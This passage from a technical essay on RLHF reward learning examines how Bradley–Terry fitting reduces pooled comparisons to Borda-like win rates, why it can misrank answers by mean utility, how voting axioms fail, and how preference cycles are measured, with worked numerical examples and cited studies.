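None of these quantities measures intensity. Population Two has the same groups as Population One and the same three answers, but different utilities:

| | Share of people | P | H | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minority | 30% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean utility | | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

The majority still ranks the answers P, H, G and the minority still ranks them G, H, P, so every comparison has the same result as in Population One. Repeating the comparisons, allowing abstentions or collecting complete rankings would not distinguish the two populations either, because everyone answers consistently and no one is indifferent. But P has the highest mean utility here, while in Population One H has the highest and P the lowest. Any method that learns only from these choices must produce the same reward for both populations, so its ranking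 of the answers by mean utility is wrong in at least one of them.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) consider a learning algorithm with unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers. A randomly drawn person makes each comparison and picks the answer with the higher utility. The paper proves that for any algorithm that always gives the same output for the same data, there is some population whose mean utilities rank the answers differently from the learned reward.

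The proof requires only two answers, A and B, and two equal groups of people in each population. Everybody values A at 0. In the first population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for a mean of 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for a mean of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so the algorithm gives the same ranking for both, even though B is better than A on average in the first and worse in the second.

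Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate why this might matter with an imagined chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The minority who qualify need the information badly. Because a mild preference and an urgent need each count as one vote, training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. But they add that weighing intensity isn't always desirable, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

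In some populations, comparisons can be enough to rank answers by mean utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry reward gives this ranking if people's deviations from the mean are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each answer, subject to a mild technical condition. Random lapses of judgement might produce such deviations. Population One's deviations don't follow the same distribution for each answer, because people's utilities for P are either 0.3 above the mean or 0.7 below it, while everyone has the same utility for H.

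Real people may be less decisive than this, and their wavering may reveal how much they care. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the more consistently someone chooses A over B, the larger the gap between the utilities of A and B for that person. If a developer could watch one person choose between A and B many times, how often they chose each would show how strongly they preferred one to the other.

Pooling destroys this information. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that no method can learn the ranking of answers by mean utility without some information about who gave which label. The result holds for at least two answers and two types of user, under any model in which the chance of choosing an answer changes continuously with the utility gap.

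For example, suppose that 70% of people value A 1 unit more than B, and 30% value B 3 units more than A. Under the Bradley–Terry model the pooled win rate of A is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 52.6%

A wins 52.6% of comparisons, although B's mean utility is 0.2 higher. The win rate would be the same if everyone valued A about 0.1 more than B, but in that case A would be better.

The information that Shirali and colleagues ask for can be as simple as a record of which labels came from the same person. With that record, developers can train a network to predict how likely one person is to make two given choices, even if the choices concern different prompts. Giving the network the same question twice then yields an estimate of the variance in choice probabilities between people, which is a quarter of τ when nobody abstains. Dividing this estimate by the squared slope of the choice curve gives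 an approximate variance for the utility gap.

They use that variance to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO). In a simulation with three equally common types of user, ordinary DPO favoured compromise answers, and the corrected version moved towards the answers with the highest mean utility. The correction works only as well as the assumed link between utility and wavering holds. It would not help with Populations One and Two, because nobody in them wavers.

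### Choosing among three or more

Another way to learn more from each person is to offer more than two answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study a model in which every answer has known features, such as length or formality, and a person's utility for an answer is the sum of its features, weighted by that person's own weights β. The chance that a person picks an answer is proportional to the exponential of its utility, which is the Bradley–Terry model for two answers and its natural extension for longer lists. The aim is to recover the distribution of β across the population when each person makes only one choice.

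Even with infinitely many people, two-way choices can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. If half the population gives the features weights β and the other half gives them weights −β, whatever one half likes, the other dislikes to the same degree. Choices between any two options then split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about any feature.

Adding a third answer can help distinguish people who disagree from people who are indifferent. Suppose the only feature is length, scored −1 for a short answer, 0 for a medium one and 1 for a long one, and half the people give length a weight of 2 while the other half give it −2. When asked to choose the best of the three, 44% pick the short answer, 12% the medium and 44% the long. If nobody cared about length, each answer would get a third of the votes.

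Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and others. Under this theorem, the distribution of β is identifiable if utility is linear in the known features, the noise has the assumed form, the features vary enough between questions, and some further mild conditions hold. Each person only has to answer one question, by naming their favourite of the three answers.

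The same threshold appears in a different model. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the utilities of answers follow a joint normal distribution. It proves that pairwise choices can't identify the correlations between those utilities, but best-of-three choices can.

These theorems depend on their models, but a third option can add information without any model. If everyone in Population One names their favourite of the three answers, P gets 70% of the votes, G gets 30% and H gets none. The pairwise win rates don't determine these shares, because a different population could produce the same rates. Suppose 40% of people ranked the answers P, H, G, 30% ranked them H, P, G, and 30% ranked them G, P, H. P would still beat both H and G, and H would still beat G, all with 70% of the vote, but H would be the favourite of 30% of people.

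Developers sometimes have this information and throw it away, as OpenAI did when it split the InstructGPT contractors' rankings into pairs.

Three-way choices can't replace repeats, though. If everyone ranked the answers P, H, G on 70% of occasions and G, H, P on the other 30%, a single ranking from each person would look exactly like Population One. Chidambaram and colleagues can separate differences between people from inconsistency only by assuming what form the inconsistency takes, which repeats would measure. Saravanan and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, with repeats showing whether disagreement persists and rankings helping to describe its structure.

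More detail about preferences doesn't determine how to combine them, either. In Population One, H has the highest mean utility but is nobody's favourite, so a developer who asked people to vote for the best of three answers and rewarded the winner would still train the model to give P.

### When both answers are acceptable

A comparison also leaves out whether either answer is any good. Someone who slightly prefers one of two excellent answers gives the same label as someone who slightly prefers one of two useless ones. The reward has the same gap, since it has no zero point to separate good answers from bad ones.

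Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice in *Hidden Consensus*. Three language models each answered the same prompts, which covered topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as language, religion and work. Twenty Malaysian participants then judged the answers, with three people assigned to each of 107 prompts. They marked each answer acceptable or not, and could accept all three or none.

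In 70% of the 321 sets of judgements, the judge accepted more than one answer. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the three judges. Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the top answer discards others that a majority also accepted. The answers in the third position came top on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted them on 73. The judges' written reasons suggest that some runners-up had merit. On a question about speaking Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national language and business communication.

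The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers, and doesn't by itself show that distinct groups supported different ones. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judge had independently had a 65% chance of accepting each answer, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers that a majority accepted. The study is also too small, with 20 participants and three judges per prompt, to establish how common the pattern is in Malaysia, as Chua and colleagues acknowledge.

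RLHF also does not necessarily discard a second-choice answer. The study did not train a reward model, and a scalar reward can give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores. A language model trained with a strong enough penalty will then continue to produce both. People can also accept two answers and still prefer one, so the 70% is not an estimate of α.

The study's evidence relates more directly to what a forced choice can't record. A participant who accepted all three answers and one who rejected all three could have ranked them in the same order. A developer who had only their comparisons couldn't tell that one of them wanted a different answer altogether. Asking people whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which they prefer, would record that difference but require one more question per answer.

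## What the Bradley–Terry score keeps: average win rates

Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward compresses the labels a second time, reducing each answer's comparisons to the number it won. Unlike the losses in collecting labels, this one can be shown with a few lines of algebra.

### Win totals are all that the fit uses

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log probability that answer i beats answer j is r(i) − log(e^r(i) + e^r(j)). The second term is the same whichever answer wins. Adding up over the whole dataset gives the log-likelihood

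Σ wins(i) × r(i) − Σ n(i, j) log(e^r(i) + e^r(j))

where wins(i) is the number of comparisons that answer i won and n(i, j) is the number of times people compared i with j. The first sum runs over answers and the second over pairs. The labels appear only in the win totals, so by the Fisher–Neyman theorem the totals are sufficient for the rewards if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the list of pairs is known.

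The formula is the same even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, so the reward still depends on the labels only through each answer's total wins. InstructGPT contractors ranked at most nine answers at once. Nine answers form 36 pairs, each with its own win rate, but have only eight independent totals, because the nine totals must add up to the number of comparisons.

At the best fit, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero for every reward, which means that

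wins(i) = Σ n(i, j) σ(r(i) − r(j)), summed over the rivals j

The right-hand side is the number of wins that the fitted model predicts. The model therefore reproduces every answer's total wins, even if it gets every individual pair wrong. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves a version of this for average win rates, with a small correction for the penalty that developers often add on large rewards. Without that penalty, the reward of an answer that won every comparison would grow forever.

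### Fitting Population One

Suppose people in Population One compare each of the three pairs equally often. The majority's choice in each pair has a win rate of 0.7, so P's two win rates add up to 1.4, H's to 1.0 and G's to 0.6. These totals are symmetric around H, so we can set r(H) = 0, r(P) = d and r(G) = −d. Matching P's total requires σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.4, which gives d ≈ 0.576.

| Pair | True win rate | Fitted win rate |
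|---|---|---|
| P over H | 0.700 | 0.640 |
| H over G | 0.700 | 0.640 |
| P over G | 0.700 | 0.760 |

By the usual standards, this is a good fit. Pukdee and colleagues show that the average loss is the sum of a fixed part, which comes from disagreement in the labels, and the KL divergence that fitting minimises. Here the fixed part is 0.611 nats per comparison and the divergence adds about 0.008. Treating every comparison as a coin flip would give a loss of 0.693, so the fit gets about 90% of the possible improvement over that baseline. A likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would need roughly 470 labels on these three pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, and most pairs in InstructGPT's data had one label.

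The reward nevertheless ranks the answers P, H, G, while mean utility ranks them H, G, P. The fit to Population Two is identical, but there P, H, G is the correct ranking. We therefore can't tell from how well a reward predicts labels whether it ranks answers by mean utility.

Populations with different win rates can also share a reward. All three in this table have the same win totals, so all three lead to rewards of 0.576, 0 and −0.576:

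| Population | P over H | H over G | P over G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population One | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| 60% rank the answers P, H, G; 20% H, G, P; 20% G, P, H | 80% | 80% | 60% |

### The Borda score

Dividing each answer's total by the number of comparisons gives its average pooled win rate, or Borda score. For Population One, the scores are 0.7 for P, 0.5 for H and 0.3 for G. The score is named after the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it.

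Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda scores if developers sample all pairs equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score. Let F(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all answers c, which is the predicted number of wins for an answer with reward t when it is compared once with every answer, including itself. By the matching condition, F(r(A)) at the best fit equals the sum of A's actual win rates, plus a half for the tie with itself. Because F increases with t, A has a higher reward than B exactly when A has a higher average win rate. This still holds with a penalty on large rewards, which only adds another increasing term to F. The argument fails if developers sample pairs unevenly, because answers are then compared with different mixes of alternatives.

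Shirali and colleagues prove a matching result for DPO. The higher an answer's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

Another result by Siththaranjan and colleagues explains what happens to strong feelings. Take one person's utility for an answer and replace it with the share of all the answers that this person values less, counting ties as half. Averaging these shares over the population gives the Borda score:

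Borda score of A = average over people of F_z(u(A, z))

Here u(A, z) is person z's utility for A, and F_z is the cumulative distribution function of z's utilities. This version counts A's tie with itself, which slightly changes the scores but not their order.

In Population One, moving from H to P raises the majority from 0.9 to 1.0 and lowers the minority from 0.9 to 0. Both groups rank P and H one place apart in a list of three, so the majority's gain of 0.1 counts as much per person as the minority's loss of 0.9, and the majority has more people.

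If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, win rates flatten differences most at the extremes. An answer that improves from average to one standard deviation above average overtakes 34% of the other answers, but one that improves from two standard deviations above average to three overtakes only 2%. An advantage of using win rates is that developers don't have to compare one person's utilities with another's.

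Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial answers numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility was its number. From 0.8 upwards, the utility was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the mean was still the number. An ordinary reward model trained on comparisons closely followed the Borda score instead of the mean. The answer numbered 1 has a mean utility of 1, but its Borda score works out to be the same as that of the answer numbered 0.45, whose utility is always 0.45.

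### When the score does rank by mean utility

The two rankings agree under the condition described earlier, that people's deviations from the mean are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each. Suppose A has a higher mean utility than B. Since the distributions of their utilities differ only in the mean, A beats any third answer at least as often as B does. A also beats B more than half the time, so A has the higher Borda score.

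Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the deviations only need to match within a prompt. A match seems plausible when the answers have similar content, but much less plausible when one answer contains something a few people badly need, such as the Pell Grant information, or something many people would find offensive.

The Bradley–Terry ranking can differ from the ranking by mean utility even when the majority agrees with the latter on every pair. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value A at 10, B at 3 and C at 2. Another 30% value A at 0, B at 3 and C at 2, and the remaining 10% value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2.

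| | Mean utility | Win rates against the other two | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.60 |
| B | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 0.65 |
| C | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 0.25 |

A has more than twice the mean utility of B and beats both B and C, but B gets the highest reward because it beats C so reliably. Here the reward ranks a compromise above a divisive answer, the opposite of Population One.

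Opinion surveys allow a rough test of the condition. If it held, the answer with the higher mean utility would do at least as well against every rival, and changing how often each rival appeared could not alter the ranking. Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of different groups for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of these questions (20%), changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking, so the condition must fail for at least those questions.

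One example is a survey question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The third of the four options had the highest Borda score, although no group (Republicans, Democrats or the remaining respondents) liked it best. The fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. These estimates depend on an assumed model of choice, and survey options are not chatbot answers, so we can't infer from the 20% figure how often the condition fails in RLHF. But it does suggest that failures are common when people have real differences of opinion.

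A wrong ranking may reduce average usefulness only slightly. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one when the answers in the training data have the same distribution as the starting model's own. When the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but they find it moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

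### Rivals and misreporting

An answer's average win rate depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose the developers of a model for Population One add two versions of H that everybody ranks just below the original. P still beats every rival with 70% of the vote, so its Borda score stays at 0.70. H now beats two of its four rivals unanimously, and its score rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The reward then ranks H first, although nobody has changed their mind about P or H. In this case the change favours the answer with the highest mean utility, but adding worse versions of a bad answer would raise that answer's score in the same way.

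Language models often produce several similar answers to one prompt, so this could easily happen by accident. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-duplicate can substantially change the rewards that standard fitting produces. They propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, near-duplicates changed the ordinary reward considerably more than the weighted one. To use the method, developers must choose a similarity measure, and so decide which differences between answers matter.

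*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though a majority prefers blue to both other colours. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two.

The three people who prefer blue could also win by lying. If they claim to rank the colours blue, green, red, then red drops to 4 points, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. In RLHF they would do this by choosing green over red in every comparison of the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid contractors who label unrelated prompts probably have little reason to lie. The risk seems greater when developers collect feedback from the public on political topics, where organised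 groups may care about the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed alternative, the Median-of-MLEs, that is approximately strategyproof, meaning that labellers can gain little by lying.

### Voting axioms for reward fitting

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, judge voting rules by axioms such as these:

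- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule produces that ranking.
- **Condorcet consistency:** an answer that beats every rival by majority vote comes first.

The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, because if everyone ranks A above B, then A beats every other rival at least as often as B does. It fails the two majority axioms, as the colours show.

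These facts apply to reward models that can give each answer any score. In practice, a reward model calculates the score from features of the answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear rewards, in which each answer has a fixed list of features x and the reward is the weighted sum θ · x. Substituting this reward into the log-likelihood shows that the labels affect the fit only through the sum of the winning answers' features. With two features, that sum is two numbers, however many answers people compare. Ge and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses can then violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

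Their proof starts from three answers that two groups rank in opposite orders, as in Population One. With the same letters and group sizes, suppose the features are (2, 1) for P, (1, 1) for H and (0, 0) for G. The majority gives the features weights (1, 1), so its utilities are 3, 2 and 0. The minority gives them weights (−1, 0), so its utilities are −2, −1 and 0. The best linear reward has weights (0.576, 0). It reproduces the reward gaps from Population One and gives the second feature no weight, although the majority likes that feature and the minority is indifferent to it.

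Suppose the model scores a new version of G with features (−0.1, 0.2). Both groups value it 0.1 more than the original, but its reward is about 0.06 lower. Adding comparisons of the two versions to the training data may not fix this, because Ge and colleagues prove that the fit can still reverse a unanimous preference in its own training data if the two answers are close enough.

Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of fixed width. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the networks behind current language models. They explain that when groups disagree about a pair, a large reward gap produces a high loss whichever answer it favours.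 This limits the size of the rewards, and the fit depends mostly on pairs that are common or have very different features, so a unanimous preference between two similar answers has little influence.

Thousands of labellers are rarely unanimous, so these failures may matter little for ordinary RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles. If the axiom fails there, an answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward.

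### Restoring the axioms

Ge and colleagues first try a loss that penalises disagreement with the majority on each pair, rather than with each voter. This restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, and they prove that no linear rule based only on majority choices can satisfy Pareto optimality. They then construct a rule that satisfies both, using the Copeland score, which is the number of rivals an answer beats by majority vote. The rule considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From the answers that these rankings allow in first place, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills each later place in the same way. To apply the rule, developers would need to know which preferences are unanimous, which they could only estimate from a sample.

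Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. They represent a comparison by the difference between the two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. If the directions are spread evenly and the lengths are equal, the best linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, provided at least two voters want different things. Spreading the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Even when both conditions hold, the reward can violate pairwise majority consistency, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this property is always desirable. With two groups that want different things, the property would make the reward switch completely from one group's preferences to the other's once the first group's share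 fell below 50%.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes it as obvious that the final ranking should agree with unanimous and majority preferences. Population One suggests that this may not be enough. Its reward satisfies all three axioms, since no preferences are unanimous, the ranking P, H, G matches the majority on every pair, and P beats both rivals. Yet P has the lowest mean utility. Restoring the axioms would correct the result for the colours, if the majority should decide, but it wouldn't make the reward sensitive to how much people care.

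Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if reward fitting violates basic axioms. They point out that developers usually collect at most one label per pair, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1. If people compare every pair once, an answer's win total equals its Copeland score, the number of rivals it beat, and the fit satisfies both majority axioms. When a pair has several labels, they suggest replacing those labels with the majority's choice, which has the same effect.

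With one label per pair, however, the "majority" is a single person. If a randomly chosen member of Population One labels each pair, P wins both of its comparisons only 49% of the time. H wins both of its comparisons 21% of the time and G 9%, and the remaining 21% of datasets contain a preference cycle. The axioms hold for the labels but not necessarily for the population. A neural network also combines evidence from similar prompts, so with enough data it probably learns something closer to the pooled win rates, and therefore to the Borda score. The one-label result is thus a weak explanation for RLHF's success. A majority vote over several labels per pair follows the population's majority more reliably, but it gives a 51% majority the same weight as a unanimous one.

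Developers can calculate both Borda and Copeland scores from pooled win rates. A model that predicted a win rate for each pair of answers, instead of a score for each answer, would therefore let them compare several voting rules on the same data before choosing one. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for each place in a voter's ranking, only the Borda count and equivalent rules can be calculated from pooled win rates alone.

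## Preference cycles and the limits of a richer representation

Scores can reproduce a table of pooled win rates only if the rates fit together in a particular way, and Population One's rates do not. A preference cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is a worse problem because no set of scores can place the winner above the loser in every pair.

### The triangle condition

If p is the pooled win rate of A over B, let ℓ(A, B) be the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, ℓ(A, B) = r(A) − r(B). Adding the log-odds around a triangle of answers makes each reward appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels:

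ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0

Conversely, if people have compared every pair and every triangle adds up to zero, we can reproduce all the win rates by giving one answer, A, a reward of 0 and every other answer X a reward of ℓ(X, A).

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, compare this with a currency market. If nobody can profit by changing dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars, and the same is true of every other set of three currencies, then each currency has a single price. They checked the exchange rates between seven currencies and found no loop that yielded a profit. Traders quickly remove any such opportunity in a currency market, but nothing similar forces people's preferences to be consistent.

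| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population that follows the Bradley–Terry model | 64% | 64% | 24% | 0 |
| Population One (A = P, B = H, C = G) | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.847 |
| Cycle | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.08 |

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of a preference cycle in which each of three answers beats the next with probability 2/3. The log-odds of each comparison are therefore ln 2, and they sum to 3 ln 2 around the cycle.

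A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give an example with three people in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. From best to worst, one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, from the eighteenth century.

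Population One fails the triangle condition but contains no cycle. The scores P, H, G rank the majority's choice higher in every pair, and their only error is in the sizes of the majorities.

### Separating scores from cycles

Jiang and colleagues developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, that splits a table of comparisons into a part that scores can express and a cyclic remainder. It finds the scores whose differences come closest to the table in squared error, then subtracts those differences from the table to get the remainder.

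For three answers that people compare equally often, the calculation is short, because the remainder is one third of the triangle's sum on each side. In Population One that is 0.282:

| Pair | Log-odds | Part due to scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| P over H | 0.847 | 0.565 | 0.282 |
| H over G | 0.847 | 0.565 | 0.282 |
| G over P | −0.847 | −1.130 | 0.282 |

The scores are 0.565, 0 and −0.565, close to the Bradley–Terry rewards of 0.576, 0 and −0.576. The remainder accounts for one ninth of the sum of the squared entries. In the cycle, all three scores are equal and the remainder accounts for the whole sum.

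The method also works with other measures of preference. If the table contains differences in vote shares instead of log-odds, and people compare every pair equally often, the scores rank answers by the Borda count.

With more answers, the remainder can show where a ranking is reliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine asking gourmets to compare hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, along with caviar, foie gras and truffles. Preferences might form a cycle within each group of three even though nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first. A ranking would then be reliable for the groups but not for the dishes within them. When some pairs have never been compared, preferences can also be consistent around every triangle but inconsistent around a longer loop. HodgeRank separates these two kinds of inconsistency.

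### What a finer representation changes

A reward model calculates each score from its internal representation (or embedding) of the answer, so two answers with the same representation must get the same score. A more detailed representation can help, but Dong and colleagues argue that it also exposes more comparisons that no score can fit.

Let p be the pooled win rate for a pair of answers, and let p̃ be the average win rate over all the pairs that have the same two representations. The excess loss is the difference between the reward model's average loss and the loss of a model that knows every pooled win rate. Dong and colleagues prove that it splits exactly into two terms, averaged over pairs:

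excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′)))]

The first term, the embedding loss, comes from merging answers that people distinguish. The second, the agreement cost, is the mismatch between the remaining win rates and those that the scores predict.

Their cyclic example shows how loss can move between the terms. Suppose each answer has two yes-or-no features, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). A representation that contains only the first feature merges A and C. A beats B two times in three and C beats B one time in three, so the merged answer has an even chance against B. Equal scores fit that perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero, while the embedding loss is 0.057 nats for each pair of different answers. Adding the second feature separates A from C and removes the embedding loss, but it also exposes the cycle. The best available scores are still equal, so the agreement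 cost rises to 0.057 nats and the total loss is unchanged.

The finer representation has not raised the lowest achievable excess loss either, and it never can, because developers can use it to calculate any reward they could calculate from a coarser representation it contains. A finer representation can raise the agreement cost, but if the scores are fitted fully, the embedding loss falls by at least as much.

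The loss in agreement doesn't have to rise with a finer representation either. Munos and colleagues describe a set of nine numbers, based on a well-known dice puzzle, in which the higher number always wins, so there is no cycle. But if we merge the numbers into the groups {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, each group beats the next in five of the nine possible pairings, and the last beats the first equally often. A representation that merged answers this way would create a cycle, which a finer one would remove.

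Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the agreement cost, based on how often cycles occur, never falls as the representation becomes finer. The bound applies only to rewards whose predicted win rates are no more extreme than p̃. The best Bradley–Terry fit to Population One violates this condition, which they describe as mild, because it predicts a 76% win rate for a pair whose win rate is 70%.

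### Tests on jokes, sushi and chatbots

Dong and colleagues measured both terms on artificial and real data. For the artificial data, they invented several types of annotator, whose utilities combined a shared ranking, a cyclic component that varied between types, and random noise. They gave each item a random binary code and made the representation finer by revealing more digits of the code.

The real data came from Jester, a collection of joke ratings; Sushi, a set of people's rankings of kinds of sushi; and MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chatbot conversations. The ratings and rankings were converted into pairwise preferences, and the items were represented using pretrained language networks. On every dataset, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation became more detailed. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

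The best achievable total can't rise, so something other than the detail itself must explain an intermediate minimum. In the DPO tests, Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of merged answers, without refitting to lower the total. They did refit the scores in the reward-model tests, where the minimum may reflect incomplete fitting, sampling error, or groupings that did not nest inside one another. The results therefore support the claim that disagreement becomes visible at finer resolution more strongly than the claim that developers should use coarser representations.

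When training is repeated, each round's reward shifts the next round's data towards high-scoring answers. The embedding error and the frequency of cycles do not necessarily fall from one round to the next. In a ten-round test on artificial data, the total excess loss increased.

The split closely resembles the identity from simulation-based inference that separates the loss in a summary from the error of its decoder. Dong and colleagues don't draw this comparison, so it is an analogy rather than a published result, but the terms match one for one:

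| Simulation-based inference | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Unknown quantity θ | A randomly drawn person's choice |
| Full data Y | The two answers |
| Summary S | Their two representations |
| Correct distribution given the summary | p̃ |
| Decoder's distribution Q | σ(r(y) − r(y′)) |

The embedding loss corresponds to the loss in the summary, and the agreement cost corresponds to the decoder's error. Better training can in principle eliminate a flexible decoder's error, but a reward model's decoder can only subtract one score from another, so part of its error remains however well developers train it. A decoder that processed both representations together could remove that part.

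### How common cycles are

The available measurements mostly concern other kinds of choice. Jiang and colleagues applied their method to six films from a Netflix dataset with about 480,000 customers, using only pairs of films that the same customer had rated in the same month. The cyclic remainder made up 30% of the squared total when they counted which film each customer rated higher, and 77% when they used the difference in stars. They also report 115% for a third measure, although by their own definition the share can't exceed 100%, so these figures are best treated as rough. The figures also don't measure how common cycles are, since a table without any majority cycle can have a cyclic remainder, as Population One does.

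*Beyond Arrow* (2026) does count cycles, but it uses measurements as voters instead of people. It compares language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and counts each measure, such as accuracy, running time or output length, as a vote for the model that does better on it. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle. A single person who weighs several criteria could have cyclic preferences for the same reason. Suppose the rankings of A, B and C on three criteria follow the same pattern as the rankings of the three people above. A person who goes by the majority of criteria will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

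Theory also suggests that cycles are almost inevitable. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show that the probability of at least one cycle in a panel's majority votes approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The panel has at least three labellers, who each rank the answers strictly and independently of one another. The result holds if all rankings are equally likely, or if they follow a Luce model, which gives every answer a positive weight and fills each place in the ranking by drawing from the remaining answers in proportion to their weights. The result is about a growing number of answers, not a growing number of labellers as Dong and colleagues describe it.

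When there are many answers, it is easy to get at least one cycle. If three labellers rank the answers at random, any particular three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. Nine answers contain 84 sets of three, so on average between four and five of those sets would form cycles.

The theorem also has limited implications for large populations. In a Luce model with weights w, the share of people who rank answer i above answer j is w(i)/(w(i) + w(j)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r = ln w, so the win rates across the whole population satisfy the triangle condition exactly. The cycles appear because a panel is a small sample of that population. For a fixed set of answers with different weights, they would disappear as the panel grew.

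Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. Their test is whether some set of rewards gives the majority's choice in every pair the higher reward. Ignoring ties, this is possible exactly when the majority votes contain no cycle. Population One passes this test, although no set of rewards reproduces its win rates.

The same sampling effect is the main reason to distrust raw counts of cycles. Population One has no majority cycle, yet 21% of its datasets with one label per pair contain a cycle, and taking a majority vote of 11 people per pair only lowers the figure to 7%. Many cycles in single-label datasets could therefore be noise, which more votes per pair would remove while leaving the real cycles.

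Some cycles remain. Jiang and colleagues argue that cyclic patterns are often a real feature of the data, and that when the remainder is large there is no reason to think the scores are more informative than the cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models, which developers sometimes use in place of human labellers. A model's repeated choices can form a cycle because it switches between several consistent orderings, and the paper's method can recover those orderings from the combined results.

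### Keeping the whole table

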